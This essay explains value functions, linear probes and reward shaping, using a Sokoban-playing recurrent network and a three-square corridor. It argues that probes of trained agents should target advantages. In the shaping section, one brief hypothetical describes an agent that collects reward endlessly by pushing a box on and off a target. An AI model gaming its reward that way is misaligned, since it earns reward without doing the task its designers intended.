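# Which value function a probe should target in a trained agent

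## Value functions, trained agents and probes

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. The training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. A value function gives the expected total reward from a given situation onwards. Almost every reinforcement learning algorithm uses one, and researchers who study trained agents often look for one inside the agent's neural network. They usually do this with a probe, a small model that they fit to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units hold while it runs.

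*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) describes linear probes fitted to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The probes predicted the network's own forecast of its reward, accounting for 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance depending on the layer. The reward the network goes on to collect and the reward a perfect player would collect from the same position would also have been reasonable targets, but a high score on either would have meant something different.

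### From rewards to value functions

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, gives the standard definitions, and this section illustrates them with Sokoban. A state s is a complete description of the situation, which in Sokoban means the positions of the walls, boxes, targets and player. Many agents see only part of the state, called an observation. An action a in Sokoban is a move in one of four directions. The reward r is -0.1 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. A policy pi is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

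The return G is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor gamma, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r_0 + gamma r_1 + gamma^2 r_2 + ...

Even the return of a known sequence of moves depends on the discount factor, gamma. Suppose the player is five steps from pushing the last box onto its target. Each step gives a reward of -0.1, and the fifth also gives 11. Without discounting, the return is 10.5. With gamma at 0.97, the value Taufeeque and colleagues used in training, it is about 9.3.

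The on-policy value is the return to expect, on average, if the agent starts in state s and goes on following its own policy:

V^pi(s) = E[G | start in s, follow pi]

The optimal value is the return to expect from the same state under the best possible policy:

V*(s) = the maximum of V^pi(s) over all policies pi

The action value is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on:

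Q(s,a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow pi]

The advantage is the difference between the value of one action and the average over the actions the policy would take:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V^pi(s)

Suppose the player five steps from the end can also take a seven-step route, and the policy picks each route with equal probability. The short route returns about 9.3 and the long one about 8.5, which are the action values of the two first moves. V^pi is their average, 8.9. V* is 9.3, because a perfect player always takes the short route. The advantages are +0.4 for the short route and -0.4 for the long one. This board position therefore has five different numbers attached to it under a single reward function, and a paper could loosely call almost any of them "the value".

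The gap between V^pi and V* is small in this example, but it can be larger. By the end of training, the Sokoban network solved 76.6% of a set of medium-difficulty levels. On the rest, it accumulated step penalties until time ran out, while a perfect player would have finished and collected the bonus.

One more relation matters for how agents learn these functions. The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, on average over what the policy and the environment may do:

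V^pi(s) = E[r + gamma V^pi(s')]

This is the Bellman equation for V^pi, where s' is the next state. The equation for V* has the same form, but it takes the best action at each step instead of averaging over the policy's actions. With the Bellman equation, an algorithm can use its estimate for the next state to correct its estimate for the current one, without waiting for the episode (one complete run, such as one attempt at a level) to end.

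### Actor and critic

Many agents contain two trained parts, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that predicts the return. During training, the algorithm compares the reward an action leads to with the critic's prediction. It makes the action more probable if the reward is higher than predicted and less probable if it is lower.

The Sokoban agent's actor and critic share one network. Its recurrent layers feed a common layer of 256 units. The actor's preferences over moves are a linear function of that layer, and the critic's value estimate, a single number, is another. Training the critic therefore also shapes the activations the actor uses, so it would be unsurprising to find the critic's estimate in them. Finding it at the common layer would be trivial, because a linear probe trained to predict the critic's output could copy the critic's own linear function exactly. Taufeeque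 and colleagues probed the earlier recurrent layers, where that function does not guarantee a high score.

Other designs put the actor and the critic on separate networks, so the critic's errors never adjust the actor's weights directly. If a probe finds information about value in such an actor, that information is there for another reason, perhaps because it helps in choosing actions or because it is easy to compute from things the actor needs anyway.

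Some agents, such as those trained with REINFORCE, have no critic. The algorithm plays out an episode, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and raises the probability of the action in proportion to that sum. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue that even REINFORCE relies on value estimates, because the observed return it needs for learning is a single-sample estimate of Q. They call this estimate "volatile" because the agent does not keep it between episodes or use it when acting. This matters for probing because REINFORCE trains no part of the network to hold values, even though it needs them to learn.

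Value-based agents learn action values and have no separate actor. Their policy is to take the action with the highest estimated value, so changing the estimates can change what the agent does. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, the critic's output is not used to choose moves, and deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent plays.

### How researchers fit and score a probe

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes as a general tool for studying deep networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe has its own weights, and training them does not change the network.

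To probe for value, a researcher lets the trained agent play many episodes and records the activations h at each step, together with a label y, the quantity that the probe is to predict. A linear probe predicts

y_hat = w . h + b

where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. The fitting procedure picks the w and b that make the squared errors as small as possible on the recorded steps. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded their network on hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when its plan was still forming. Their full-board probe had 6,400 inputs per layer. With that many weights a probe can match accidents of the sample, so they added a penalty on the size of the weights.

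A more important safeguard is to score the probe on held-out data, meaning steps not used to fit it. Holding out whole episodes is safer than holding out scattered steps, because neighbouring steps in an episode have nearly the same board and nearly the same label.

For a continuous label the usual score is R-squared, the share of the label's variance that the probe accounts for:

R^2 = 1 - (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the labels from their mean)

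A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average label. On held-out data the score can fall below 0.

Multiplying every value label by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the R-squared of an ordinary linear probe once it is refitted, because w and b absorb the change. Noise in the labels, however, lowers R-squared. The critic's output is fixed given what the network has seen, but an observed return is a single sample, which scatters around V^pi if the policy or the environment involves chance. Even a probe that read out V^pi perfectly would then score below 1 against observed returns. An R-squared of 0.7 against returns therefore cannot be compared directly with one of 0.98 against a critic, because the probe with the lower score may read out V^pi better.

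For a yes/no label, such as whether the agent went on to win, researchers usually turn w . h + b into a probability and report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen non-win. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a high value shows that the probe distinguishes better prospects from worse ones, but not that the network encodes the amount of expected reward.

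Either score needs a baseline for comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, Belinkov (2021) gives a made-up result of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. One baseline is an untrained network, on which a probe can do surprisingly well. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% on its random layers. An untrained Sokoban network would likewise preserve the positions of the boxes in some scrambled form, and a probe could partly predict the value from those alone.

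Belinkov also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who gave the probe randomised labels that it could only memorise and subtracted its score on these from its score on the real labels. Linear probes tended to do well on this measure, and more complex probes poorly. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes a related worry, that a larger probe may learn the task by itself. This worry is especially serious for value, because a big enough probe with access to the whole board could learn to evaluate Sokoban positions. Its score would then reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the agent represents.

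Testing a probe on held-out data from the same source does not reveal every failure either. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe for harmful prompts, fitted to the language model Gemma-3-4b-it, that scored 99.6% on data like its training data but 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The probe may have relied on surface patterns in the first collection. A value probe trained on only one kind of level could fail in the same way.

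### What a high score shows

If a probe passes all of these checks, a linear function can read the information from the activations, but the network may not use it. Belinkov says this is because researchers fit the probe after the network has learned its task, and the probe's score doesn't depend on what the network does with the information. In an experiment he cites, Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where some property of the sentences never varied, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

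Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations so that the probe's output changes, then checking whether the behaviour changes too. Taufeeque and colleagues did this with several probes for the Sokoban network's future moves. One probe predicted fairly well in which direction the agent would leave a given square, but editing the activations along that probe changed the agent's action as intended only about 7% of the time. This weak effect could not have been predicted from the probe's accuracy. It does not prove that the network ignores the information, because the edit may have been clumsy.

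A report that a network "represents value" thus leaves two matters open, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One question is which value function should be used as the label. In the Sokoban study, at least three labels were available: the critic's output, the observed returns, and something close to V*, which could be worked out from the shortest solutions the group had computed with a search program. Each label depends on a choice of reward function, and many choices are possible because one can rescale or reshape rewards without changing which policy is best. Settling the question requires an argument about what the agent's behaviour and training determine, because more accurate probing cannot settle it.

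The other question is whether the probe decodes a value at all. In the example with two routes, five steps left meant a return of 9.3 and seven steps left meant 8.5. If a network represented the number of steps to the end but had no estimate of reward, a linear probe could still predict the return very well on levels like that. Step count would then be a correlate of value, a quantity that rises or falls with it in the data. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs situations where they don't change together, such as two positions equally far from the end but with different rewards there.

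## How one policy fits many value functions

Two reward functions are policy-equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in a given environment. If an agent acts optimally, its behavior can't show which of the two it was trained on. Their value functions can still differ a great deal, and training a probe requires one particular value function as the label.

A corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, is enough to show this. The goal lies to the right of square 3. The agent can move left or right, and moving left in square 1 leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. With gamma at 0.9, the best policy always moves right, so V* is 10 in square 3, 0.9 x 10 = 9 in square 2 and 0.9 x 9 = 8.1 in square 1. Moving left from square 3 leads to square 2, which has a discounted value of 0.9 x 9 = 8.1, so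 the advantage of that move is 8.1 - 10 = -1.9. The same calculation gives -1.71 for moving left in square 2 and -0.81 in square 1.

### Rescaling and constant bonuses

The simplest change multiplies every reward by a positive constant c, which also multiplies every return, and therefore V, Q and A, by c. With a reward of 50 at the goal instead of 10, V* in the corridor is 40.5, 45, 50, and the best policy still moves right.

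Adding a constant bonus b to the reward of every step is harmless in some tasks and not in others. If the task never ends, the bonus adds

b + gamma b + gamma^2 b + ... = b / (1 - gamma)

to every return, whatever the agent does. V and Q rise by that amount everywhere, and no policy gains on any other. If episodes can end early, an episode with T steps left collects only b (1 - gamma^T) / (1 - gamma). That sum depends on T, and T depends on the policy, so a bonus favours dawdling and a penalty favours finishing.

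In the corridor, a bonus of 2 per step changes the best policy. Entering the goal from square 3 gives 12, but wandering up and down forever gives 2 / (1 - 0.9) = 20, so the best policy never enters the goal. A bonus of 1 leaves the best policy unchanged, because wandering gives 10 and entering the goal from square 3 gives 11. The best policy changes once the bonus exceeds about 1.11.

The Sokoban agent's step penalty is a constant of this kind, and solving the level ends the episode. Dropping the penalty from the reward as a mere offset when computing a label would therefore be a mistake.

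### Potential-based shaping

An agent learns slowly from a single reward at the end of a task, so designers often add rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. If Sokoban rewarded pushing a box onto a target but had no penalty for pushing it off, an agent could collect reward indefinitely by moving one box back and forth.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The designer chooses a function Phi of the state, the potential, and adds

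F = gamma Phi(s') - Phi(s)

to the reward of each step from s to s'. Over an episode that runs from s_0 to s_T, the added terms are

[gamma Phi(s_1) - Phi(s_0)] + gamma [gamma Phi(s_2) - Phi(s_1)] + ...

The first bracket contains +gamma Phi(s_1) and the second contributes -gamma Phi(s_1), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state until only the two ends are left:

G' = G + gamma^T Phi(s_T) - Phi(s_0)

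*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this formula to explain why shaping leaves the best policies alone. The agent's policy has no influence on the state it starts from, so every policy loses the same Phi(s_0). If the episode never ends and Phi is bounded, the other term shrinks to nothing. It is also zero if the episode ends in a terminal state where Phi is zero. Averaging over episodes then gives

V'(s) = V(s) - Phi(s)

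Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Phi(s)

These equations hold for V* and for the on-policy value of any policy, by a lemma in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the actions' order and advantages do not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) states this theorem and its converse, that no other form of added reward guarantees this. The converse applies when the designer does not know the environment's dynamics. In a known environment, other additions can also preserve the optimal policies. In the corridor, for example, a penalty of 5 for every move to the left does so because those moves were already wrong.

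The condition on terminal states is easy to break. If the corridor's goal has a potential of -20 and every other square has a potential of 0, entering the goal gives 10 + 0.9 x (-20) = -8, so the best policy avoids it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that training often cuts experience into episodes of finite length, which may stop in states with any potential. It credits Grzes (2017) with the remedy of setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The constant bonus is a special case of shaping, with Phi = -b / (1 - gamma) in every state, and it leaves the best policy unchanged as long as no state is terminal.

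*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Devlin and Kudenko later extended the guarantee to potentials that also depend on time, so the value of the same board can change with when the agent reaches it. It also reports that Behboudian and colleagues found a case where a method for converting other bonuses into potential-based form changed the optimal policy. A paper's claim that its reward is "potential-based" is therefore worth checking before relying on it.

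Part of the Sokoban reward is close to potential-based shaping. Let Phi be minus the number of boxes that are not yet on a target, which is zero on a solved board. Without discounting, the shaping term F is +1 when the agent pushes a box onto a target and -1 when it pushes one off, which matches the box rewards in Taufeeque and colleagues' setup. On levels that the agent solves, these rewards raise the value of every board by the number of boxes still to place. With gamma at 0.97, the box rewards equal F minus 0.03 per step for each box still off its target. A researcher who counts the box rewards and one who leaves them out as mere hints would therefore compute values that differ by roughly the number of unplaced boxes, and both could call the result "the value of the position".

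### Moving reward between outcomes

When an action's result depends on chance, a designer can also shift reward from one possible result to another. Suppose moving right from square 3 reaches the goal 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The reward of 10 at the goal then averages 8 per attempt. A flat reward of 8 per attempt has the same average, as does a reward of 40 for failing and nothing for succeeding. Q is the same in all three cases because the Bellman equation uses only the average reward for taking an action in a state. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state, and prove that no other change to the reward leaves Q exactly the same.

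The value function is the same in each version, but the returns of single episodes differ. An agent that succeeds at once has a return of 10, 8 or 0 from square 3, depending on the version. The labels and the amount of noise would therefore also differ for a probe trained to predict observed returns.

The agreement also breaks down if the environment changes. If the move succeeds only half the time, the average reward per attempt becomes 5, 8 and 20 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcomes have changed, some reward function with the same Q in the original environment produces them. An experimenter who alters an environment to test a value probe therefore needs to know how the reward depends on outcomes, not just Q in the old environment. Ordinary Sokoban moves involve no chance, so reward functions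 that share a Q there can differ only on transitions that never happen.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when positive rescaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. More changes to the reward are allowed if only the best policies have to stay the same. For example, the penalty for moving left in the corridor leaves V* at 8.1, 9 and 10, but it lowers V^pi for every policy that sometimes goes left, by an amount that depends on the policy.

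### The corridor with other values

A natural potential for the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, which gives -3, -2 and -1 for the three squares and 0 for the goal. A designer might well choose it to encourage progress. The step from 1 to 2 now gives 0.9 x (-2) + 3 = 1.2, the step from 2 to 3 gives 0.9 x (-1) + 2 = 1.1, and the last step gives 10 + 1 = 11. Working backwards:

V*'(3) = 11

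V*'(2) = 1.1 + 0.9 x 11 = 11

V*'(1) = 1.2 + 0.9 x 11 = 11.1

Subtracting Phi from the old values gives the same numbers. The square farthest from the goal now has the highest value, and the new values have a correlation of about -0.85 with the old ones across the three squares. Yet the best policy is still to move right everywhere, and each wrong move reduces the return by the same amount as before. Doubling the potential gives values of 14.1, 13 and 12, which reverse the original ranking and have a correlation of about -0.998 with the original values.

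A reward for getting closer makes the distant squares more valuable because value counts only the reward still to come. An agent in square 1 has all its progress rewards ahead of it, while an agent in square 3 has already collected most of them.

Choosing Phi = V* makes the new optimal value function zero in every state, since V*' = V* - V* = 0. The steps to the right now give no reward (for the last one, 10 - 10 = 0), and the steps to the left give -0.81, -1.71 and -1.9. In a deterministic environment such as this one, each step's new reward equals its advantage. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* quotes Ng, Harada and Russell's remark that a learner would then only have to learn the non-zero Q-values. An agent could play perfectly under this reward even though the value function that a probe was meant to find is zero everywhere.

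### Any function of the state will do

These potentials were convenient choices, but the argument works for every function. Take any bounded function f of the state that is zero at terminal states, and set

Phi = V* - f

V* is also zero at terminal states, because no reward comes after them, and it is bounded if the rewards are bounded and gamma is below 1. Phi is therefore a legitimate potential. Shaping with it gives

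V*' = V* - Phi = V* - (V* - f) = f

So f is the optimal value function of a reward that makes the same policies optimal. Replacing V* with V^pi in the same steps makes f the on-policy value of any chosen policy, including a poor one. This reward also ranks every other policy as the original did. Skalse and Abate similarly write that, for the wider class of reward changes that preserve only the optimal policies, one can "pick an arbitrary new value function" and then fit the rewards to it.

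For example, let f be 1 in square 2 and 0 elsewhere. The potential is then 8.1, 8 and 10 in squares 1, 2 and 3. The three steps to the right give rewards of -0.9, 1 and 0, so the values are 0 in square 3, 1 in square 2 and -0.9 + 0.9 x 1 = 0 in square 1. A unit that is active only in the middle square therefore represents the optimal value function of this reward exactly, and the usual policy is still the best one.

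| Potential in squares 1, 2, 3 | Optimal value in squares 1, 2, 3 | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.1, 9, 10 | right |
| minus the distance: -3, -2, -1 | 11.1, 11, 11 | right |
| twice that: -6, -4, -2 | 14.1, 13, 12 | right |
| V* itself: 8.1, 9, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | right |
| V* - f: 8.1, 8, 10 | 0, 1, 0 | right |

The claim that a probe "found a value function of some policy-equivalent reward" therefore excludes almost nothing. It would be true of a probe for the number of walls on a Sokoban board, if the label is set to zero on solved boards. It does exclude quantities that depend on something besides the state, such as the agent's next action, and quantities that differ between terminal states, though researchers seldom record activations there.

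### What the freedom does to probe scores

Refitting a linear probe compensates for any rescaling or constant shift of the labels, even if the scale factor is negative. For example, reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of V^pi, and a refitted probe scores just as well on the reversed values, even though the agent's policy may be the worst possible one for the reversed rewards.

Shaping is different because V - Phi need not be a rescaled and shifted copy of V. Suppose one unit in a corridor agent holds V* exactly. A probe with this unit as its only input has an R-squared of 1 on V*. On the shaped values 11.1, 11, 11, its R-squared is 0.72, the square of the correlation, and its weight is negative. The choice of reward therefore affects the score when the probe has a single input.

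Real probes have many inputs, and this usually takes the difference away again. Suppose that the activations h allow a linear readout of both V and Phi:

V = w_V . h + b_V

Phi = w_Phi . h + b_Phi

Subtracting one from the other gives

V - Phi = (w_V - w_Phi) . h + (b_V - b_Phi)

If linear probes can decode V and the potential, a linear probe can also decode the shaped value, so decoding alone cannot show which of the two value functions the network uses, or whether it uses either. Designers often choose simple features as potentials, such as distances or counts, which a probe can probably read from a network that processes the board. The number of unplaced boxes in Sokoban is a likely example. If a probe can read it, the values with and without box rewards should be about equally easy to decode.

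Combining this with the argument about arbitrary functions gives a stronger result. If the activations h depend only on the state, then so does the readout w . h + b for any weights w, even random ones. If the readout is also bounded and takes the same value at all terminal states, we can choose b to make that value zero, and the readout is then the optimal value function of a policy-equivalent reward. In this sense, every direction in the activations encodes a value function, even in an untrained network. The same holds for a recurrent network, whose activations also depend on earlier steps, if the state includes the network's memory.

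A higher R-squared for one label does not by itself show that the network favours that label, because R-squared compares a probe's errors with the spread of its labels, and shaping changes the spread. In the corridor, the variance of V* over the three squares is about 0.60, so a probe that scores 0.98 has a mean squared error of about 0.012. The shaped values 11.1, 11 and 11 have a variance of only 0.0022. The same mean squared error would be more than five times that variance, and the score would fall below zero. A fair comparison would at least report both probes' errors in units of reward alongside their scores.

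### When the training reward is known

Most rewards built this way look contrived. No designer would write down a reward that turns a detector for the middle square into a value function. Preferring the simplest reward that fits would rule out the detector, but not shaping with distances or box counts, which are simple and which designers do use. Skalse and Abate also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) on inferring a reward from behaviour when it is also unknown how well the agent pursues that reward. In that case, degenerate solutions remain even if the learning algorithm is biased towards a reward and behaviour model that are jointly simple.

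The experimenter does not need to infer the reward, because whoever trained the Sokoban network knows the reward it received at every step. Given the environment, the discount factor and the policy, that reward determines V^pi, since the Bellman equation for V^pi has only one solution, so a label computed from it is unambiguous. A paper that states its reward, discount factor and policy therefore specifies which function its probe was fitted to predict.

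The reply requires the reward of each step, however, not just the return of each episode. Skalse and colleagues prove that even the exact return of every possible episode cannot rule out any potential that is zero in the starting states. Suppose that every corridor episode starts in square 1, and let the potential be 0, 9 and 10 in squares 1, 2 and 3. The first step to the right now gives a reward of 0.9 x 9 = 8.1 and the later ones give 0. Every episode has the same discounted return as before, but the values in squares 2 and 3 have dropped from 9 and 10 to 0. This change cannot be detected from returns, even though it affects the middle of the episode, where most of a probe's data comes from.

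Training may also use more than one reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods for adapting rewards or related guidance, many of which change the reward while the agent is learning. If the reward changes, the final policy can have one value function under the reward used at the end of training and another under the reward used during most of it. Even when the reward is fixed, the learning algorithm may receive a modified version of the reward described in the agent's paper, such as a clipped one.

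Even when a probe's label is well defined, the network may compute something else. If V^pi and the potential are both decodable, we would expect a high score on V^pi whether the network computes V^pi, the shaped value, or only the quantities needed to calculate them. Observing the agent's moves on new levels would not distinguish these cases either, because potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

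An agent's training can provide evidence about its value function that its final behaviour cannot, because rewards that lead to the same policy can affect learning differently. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial action values, and that adding a constant to the potential can make learning more efficient without changing the preferences it encodes. If the network has a critic, the algorithm trained it on one particular reward, which is a reason to expect the activations to encode that reward's value function rather than a shaped version of it. This reason doesn't apply to an actor without a critic, where knowing the reward only determines which values to use as the probe's labels.

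## What a policy does determine: advantages

Because potential-based shaping lowers V(s) and every Q(s,a) by the same Phi(s), the potential cancels in the advantage:

A'(s,a) = [Q(s,a) - Phi(s)] - [V(s) - Phi(s)] = A(s,a)

In the corridor, moving left from square 2 had an advantage of -1.71 under the original reward. When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the move gives a reward of 0.9 x (-3) + 2 = -0.7, and squares 1 and 2 have values of 11.1 and 11, so the advantage is -0.7 + 0.9 x 11.1 - 11 = -1.71. Under the reward that turned a detector for the middle square into a value function, the move gives -0.71 and the two squares have values of 0 and 1, so the advantage is again -1.71.

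Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a policy has the same advantages under two reward functions, shaping and redistribution can turn one reward into the other. Their proof shapes one reward using the difference between the two value functions as the potential, which makes the value functions equal. Because the advantages already agree, the Q-functions then agree too, and the rewards can differ only by redistribution. The advantage function therefore determines everything about the reward that shaping and redistribution leave unchanged. How much of the advantage function an observer can learn from a policy depends on how the policy chooses its actions.

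### Policies that take only the best actions

A strictly optimal policy determines only that every action the agent takes has an optimal advantage of zero and every other action has an advantage of zero or less. An agent in the corridor would move right just as reliably whether moving left had an advantage of −0.001 or −1,000.

The actions an agent never takes may even be as good as the ones it takes. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits every policy. To exclude this case, Skalse and colleagues assume that the policy gives some probability to every optimal action, which means that the unused actions must be worse. The policy still doesn't determine how much worse they are. If we give each unused action any negative reward we choose, and every other action a reward of zero, then V* is zero everywhere and each action's advantage equals its reward.

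An optimal agent also stays away from parts of its environment. If every episode starts in square 2, the agent never enters square 1, and its episodes don't show which way it would go there. An experimenter can place the trained network in square 1 and read its output, but if the agent hardly visited that square in training, the output may mean little.

### Policies that choose by degrees

Many trained agents give every action a nonzero probability. Two standard models relate these probabilities to the reward, and both include a temperature tau, a positive number that sets how random the choices are.

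A Boltzmann-rational policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(A*(s,a)/tau). The best action has an advantage of zero, so the advantage of any other action follows from the ratio of the two probabilities (log is the natural logarithm):

A*(s,a) = tau log [pi(a|s) / pi(best action|s)]

A maximum-entropy policy maximises a different total. At each step it collects the reward plus tau times the entropy of its choice, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. The resulting "soft" value functions include the entropy bonuses still to come, and they satisfy

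V_soft(s) = tau log [sum over actions of exp(Q_soft(s,a)/tau)]

log pi(a|s) = [Q_soft(s,a) - V_soft(s)] / tau = A_soft(s,a) / tau

V_soft(s) only makes the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. If every Q_soft in a state rose by 100, V_soft would rise by 100 too, and the policy would not change. If we know tau, we can therefore compute the soft advantages from the action probabilities, but those probabilities carry no information about how good the state is.

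The table shows both policies for the original corridor reward, with tau at 1.

| Square | A* of left | Boltzmann probability of left | Maximum-entropy probability of left | A_soft of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.81 | 31% | 40% | -0.91 |
| 2 | -1.71 | 15% | 26% | -1.34 |
| 3 | -1.90 | 13% | 19% | -1.67 |

The maximum-entropy agent goes left more often because a detour gives it extra steps that earn entropy bonuses. A researcher who mistook it for a Boltzmann-rational agent would calculate an advantage of about -1.0 for moving left from square 2, instead of -1.71. Soft advantages also have a different zero point. They are negative for both moves from square 2 (-1.34 and -0.30), whereas ordinary on-policy advantages average zero over the policy's choices.

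### What can and cannot be inferred from the probabilities

For either model, Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, provided that we know the temperature, tau. If we don't know tau, the reward's scale is also undetermined, because multiplying both the rewards and tau by five leaves every probability the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the same freedom in terms of values. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. They take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. They then prove that exactly one reward makes this policy the maximum-entropy policy and v its soft value function:

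r(s,a) = tau log pi(a|s) + v(s) - gamma E[v(s')]

Counting the unknowns explains the result. The corridor has three squares and two moves, so a reward that depends on the square and the move consists of six numbers. The policy provides three independent probabilities, one per square. The three numbers it doesn't determine are the values of the squares.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives each action a reward of tau times its log-probability. An agent with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead, yet it behaves exactly like an agent that receives the reward of 10 at the goal. Only the second agent would seem to need an estimate of future return, but we cannot tell the two apart by their choices in the corridor.

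Retraining both agents with a different discount factor would separate them, because the agent with no reason to look ahead would keep its old probabilities and the other would change them. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two maximum-entropy agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second can make the shaped rewards identical. The theorem also requires an optimal policy for each setting. Moving a single trained network into a new environment does not meet this requirement, because the network still follows the policy it learned in the old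 one.

There is also an exception within a single environment. If we know that the reward depends only on the current state, two actions a and b in that state earn the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead. With deterministic transitions to s'_a and s'_b,

tau [log pi(a|s) - log pi(b|s)] = gamma [V_soft(s'_a) - V_soft(s'_b)]

Here the policy does determine differences in state value. Cao and colleagues show that it determines the whole reward up to a constant if and only if a chain of such comparisons connects all the states. Their result doesn't cover the Sokoban reward, because that reward depends on whether a move pushes a box onto or off a target.

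These theorems assume that we know the action probabilities exactly. A neural network outputs them, but an observer who sees only behaviour has to estimate them. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the resulting error for one reward, chosen by least squares from the many that fit.

The theorems also assume exponential discounting, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same gamma. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that under other forms of discounting, a policy generally doesn't determine enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. In its example, an agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. The agent can buy a gym membership (-1), then exercise (-16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Before it buys, exercising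 and enjoying the benefits add -16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the value of the plan. Once it is at the gym, they are worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, and going home is better. The advantage of exercising is therefore positive when calculated before the purchase and negative when calculated at the gym. This matters more for animals than for most trained networks, because behavioural research suggests that humans and other animals discount in roughly this way.

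### Adding up advantages along an episode

Advantages from successive steps add up to something simple. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, Q(s_t,a_t) is the next reward plus the value of the next state, so

A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)

If we add these over an episode, the values in between cancel, as the potentials did under shaping. The value of the terminal state is zero, which leaves

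A(s_0,a_0) + A(s_1,a_1) + ... = G - V(s_0)

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives the discounted version, which weights the advantage at step t by gamma^t. Suppose the corridor agent starts in square 2, moves left twice, bumping into the wall the second time, and then walks to the goal. Its optimal advantages are -1.71, -0.81 and three zeros, and their weighted sum is -1.71 + 0.9 x (-0.81) = -2.44. The reward of 10 arrives on the fifth step, so the return is 0.9^4 x 10 = 6.56, which is 2.44 below the starting value of 9.

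The sum of the advantages shows how far an episode's return fell short of its starting value. The difference between the sums for two episodes that start in the same state equals the difference in their returns, whichever potential the designer used. The sum cannot give V(s_0), because shaping lowers both the return G and V(s_0) by the same amount. If an agent plays perfectly, its optimal advantages are all zero, and the sum shows only that its return equalled its starting value. To recover the value of a state, a researcher also needs the rewards. The value equals the sum of the rewards from that state on minus the sum of the advantages over the same steps.

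The equation does not hold when transitions are random. Suppose moving right from square 2 works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The value of square 2 is then about 8.78. An agent that moves on the first try has a return of 9, and one that fails once has a return of 8.1. Both made only the best moves, so their optimal advantages are zero. Pan and Schölkopf add a "luck" term for each step, which is the value of the state the agent reached minus the average value of the states it might have reached. After discounting, these terms add up to 0.22 in the first episode and -0.68 in the second, which are the differences between the two returns and the value of square 2.

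### The argument for advantage as the label

The argument for training a probe on advantages starts from the principle that a claim about what an agent represents shouldn't depend on a choice of reward that doesn't affect the agent's behavior. State values depend on that choice because shaping can turn them into almost any function of the state. Action values do too, since they shift by the same potential. Advantages don't, and by the converse that Skalse and colleagues prove, switching to them loses nothing else about the reward.

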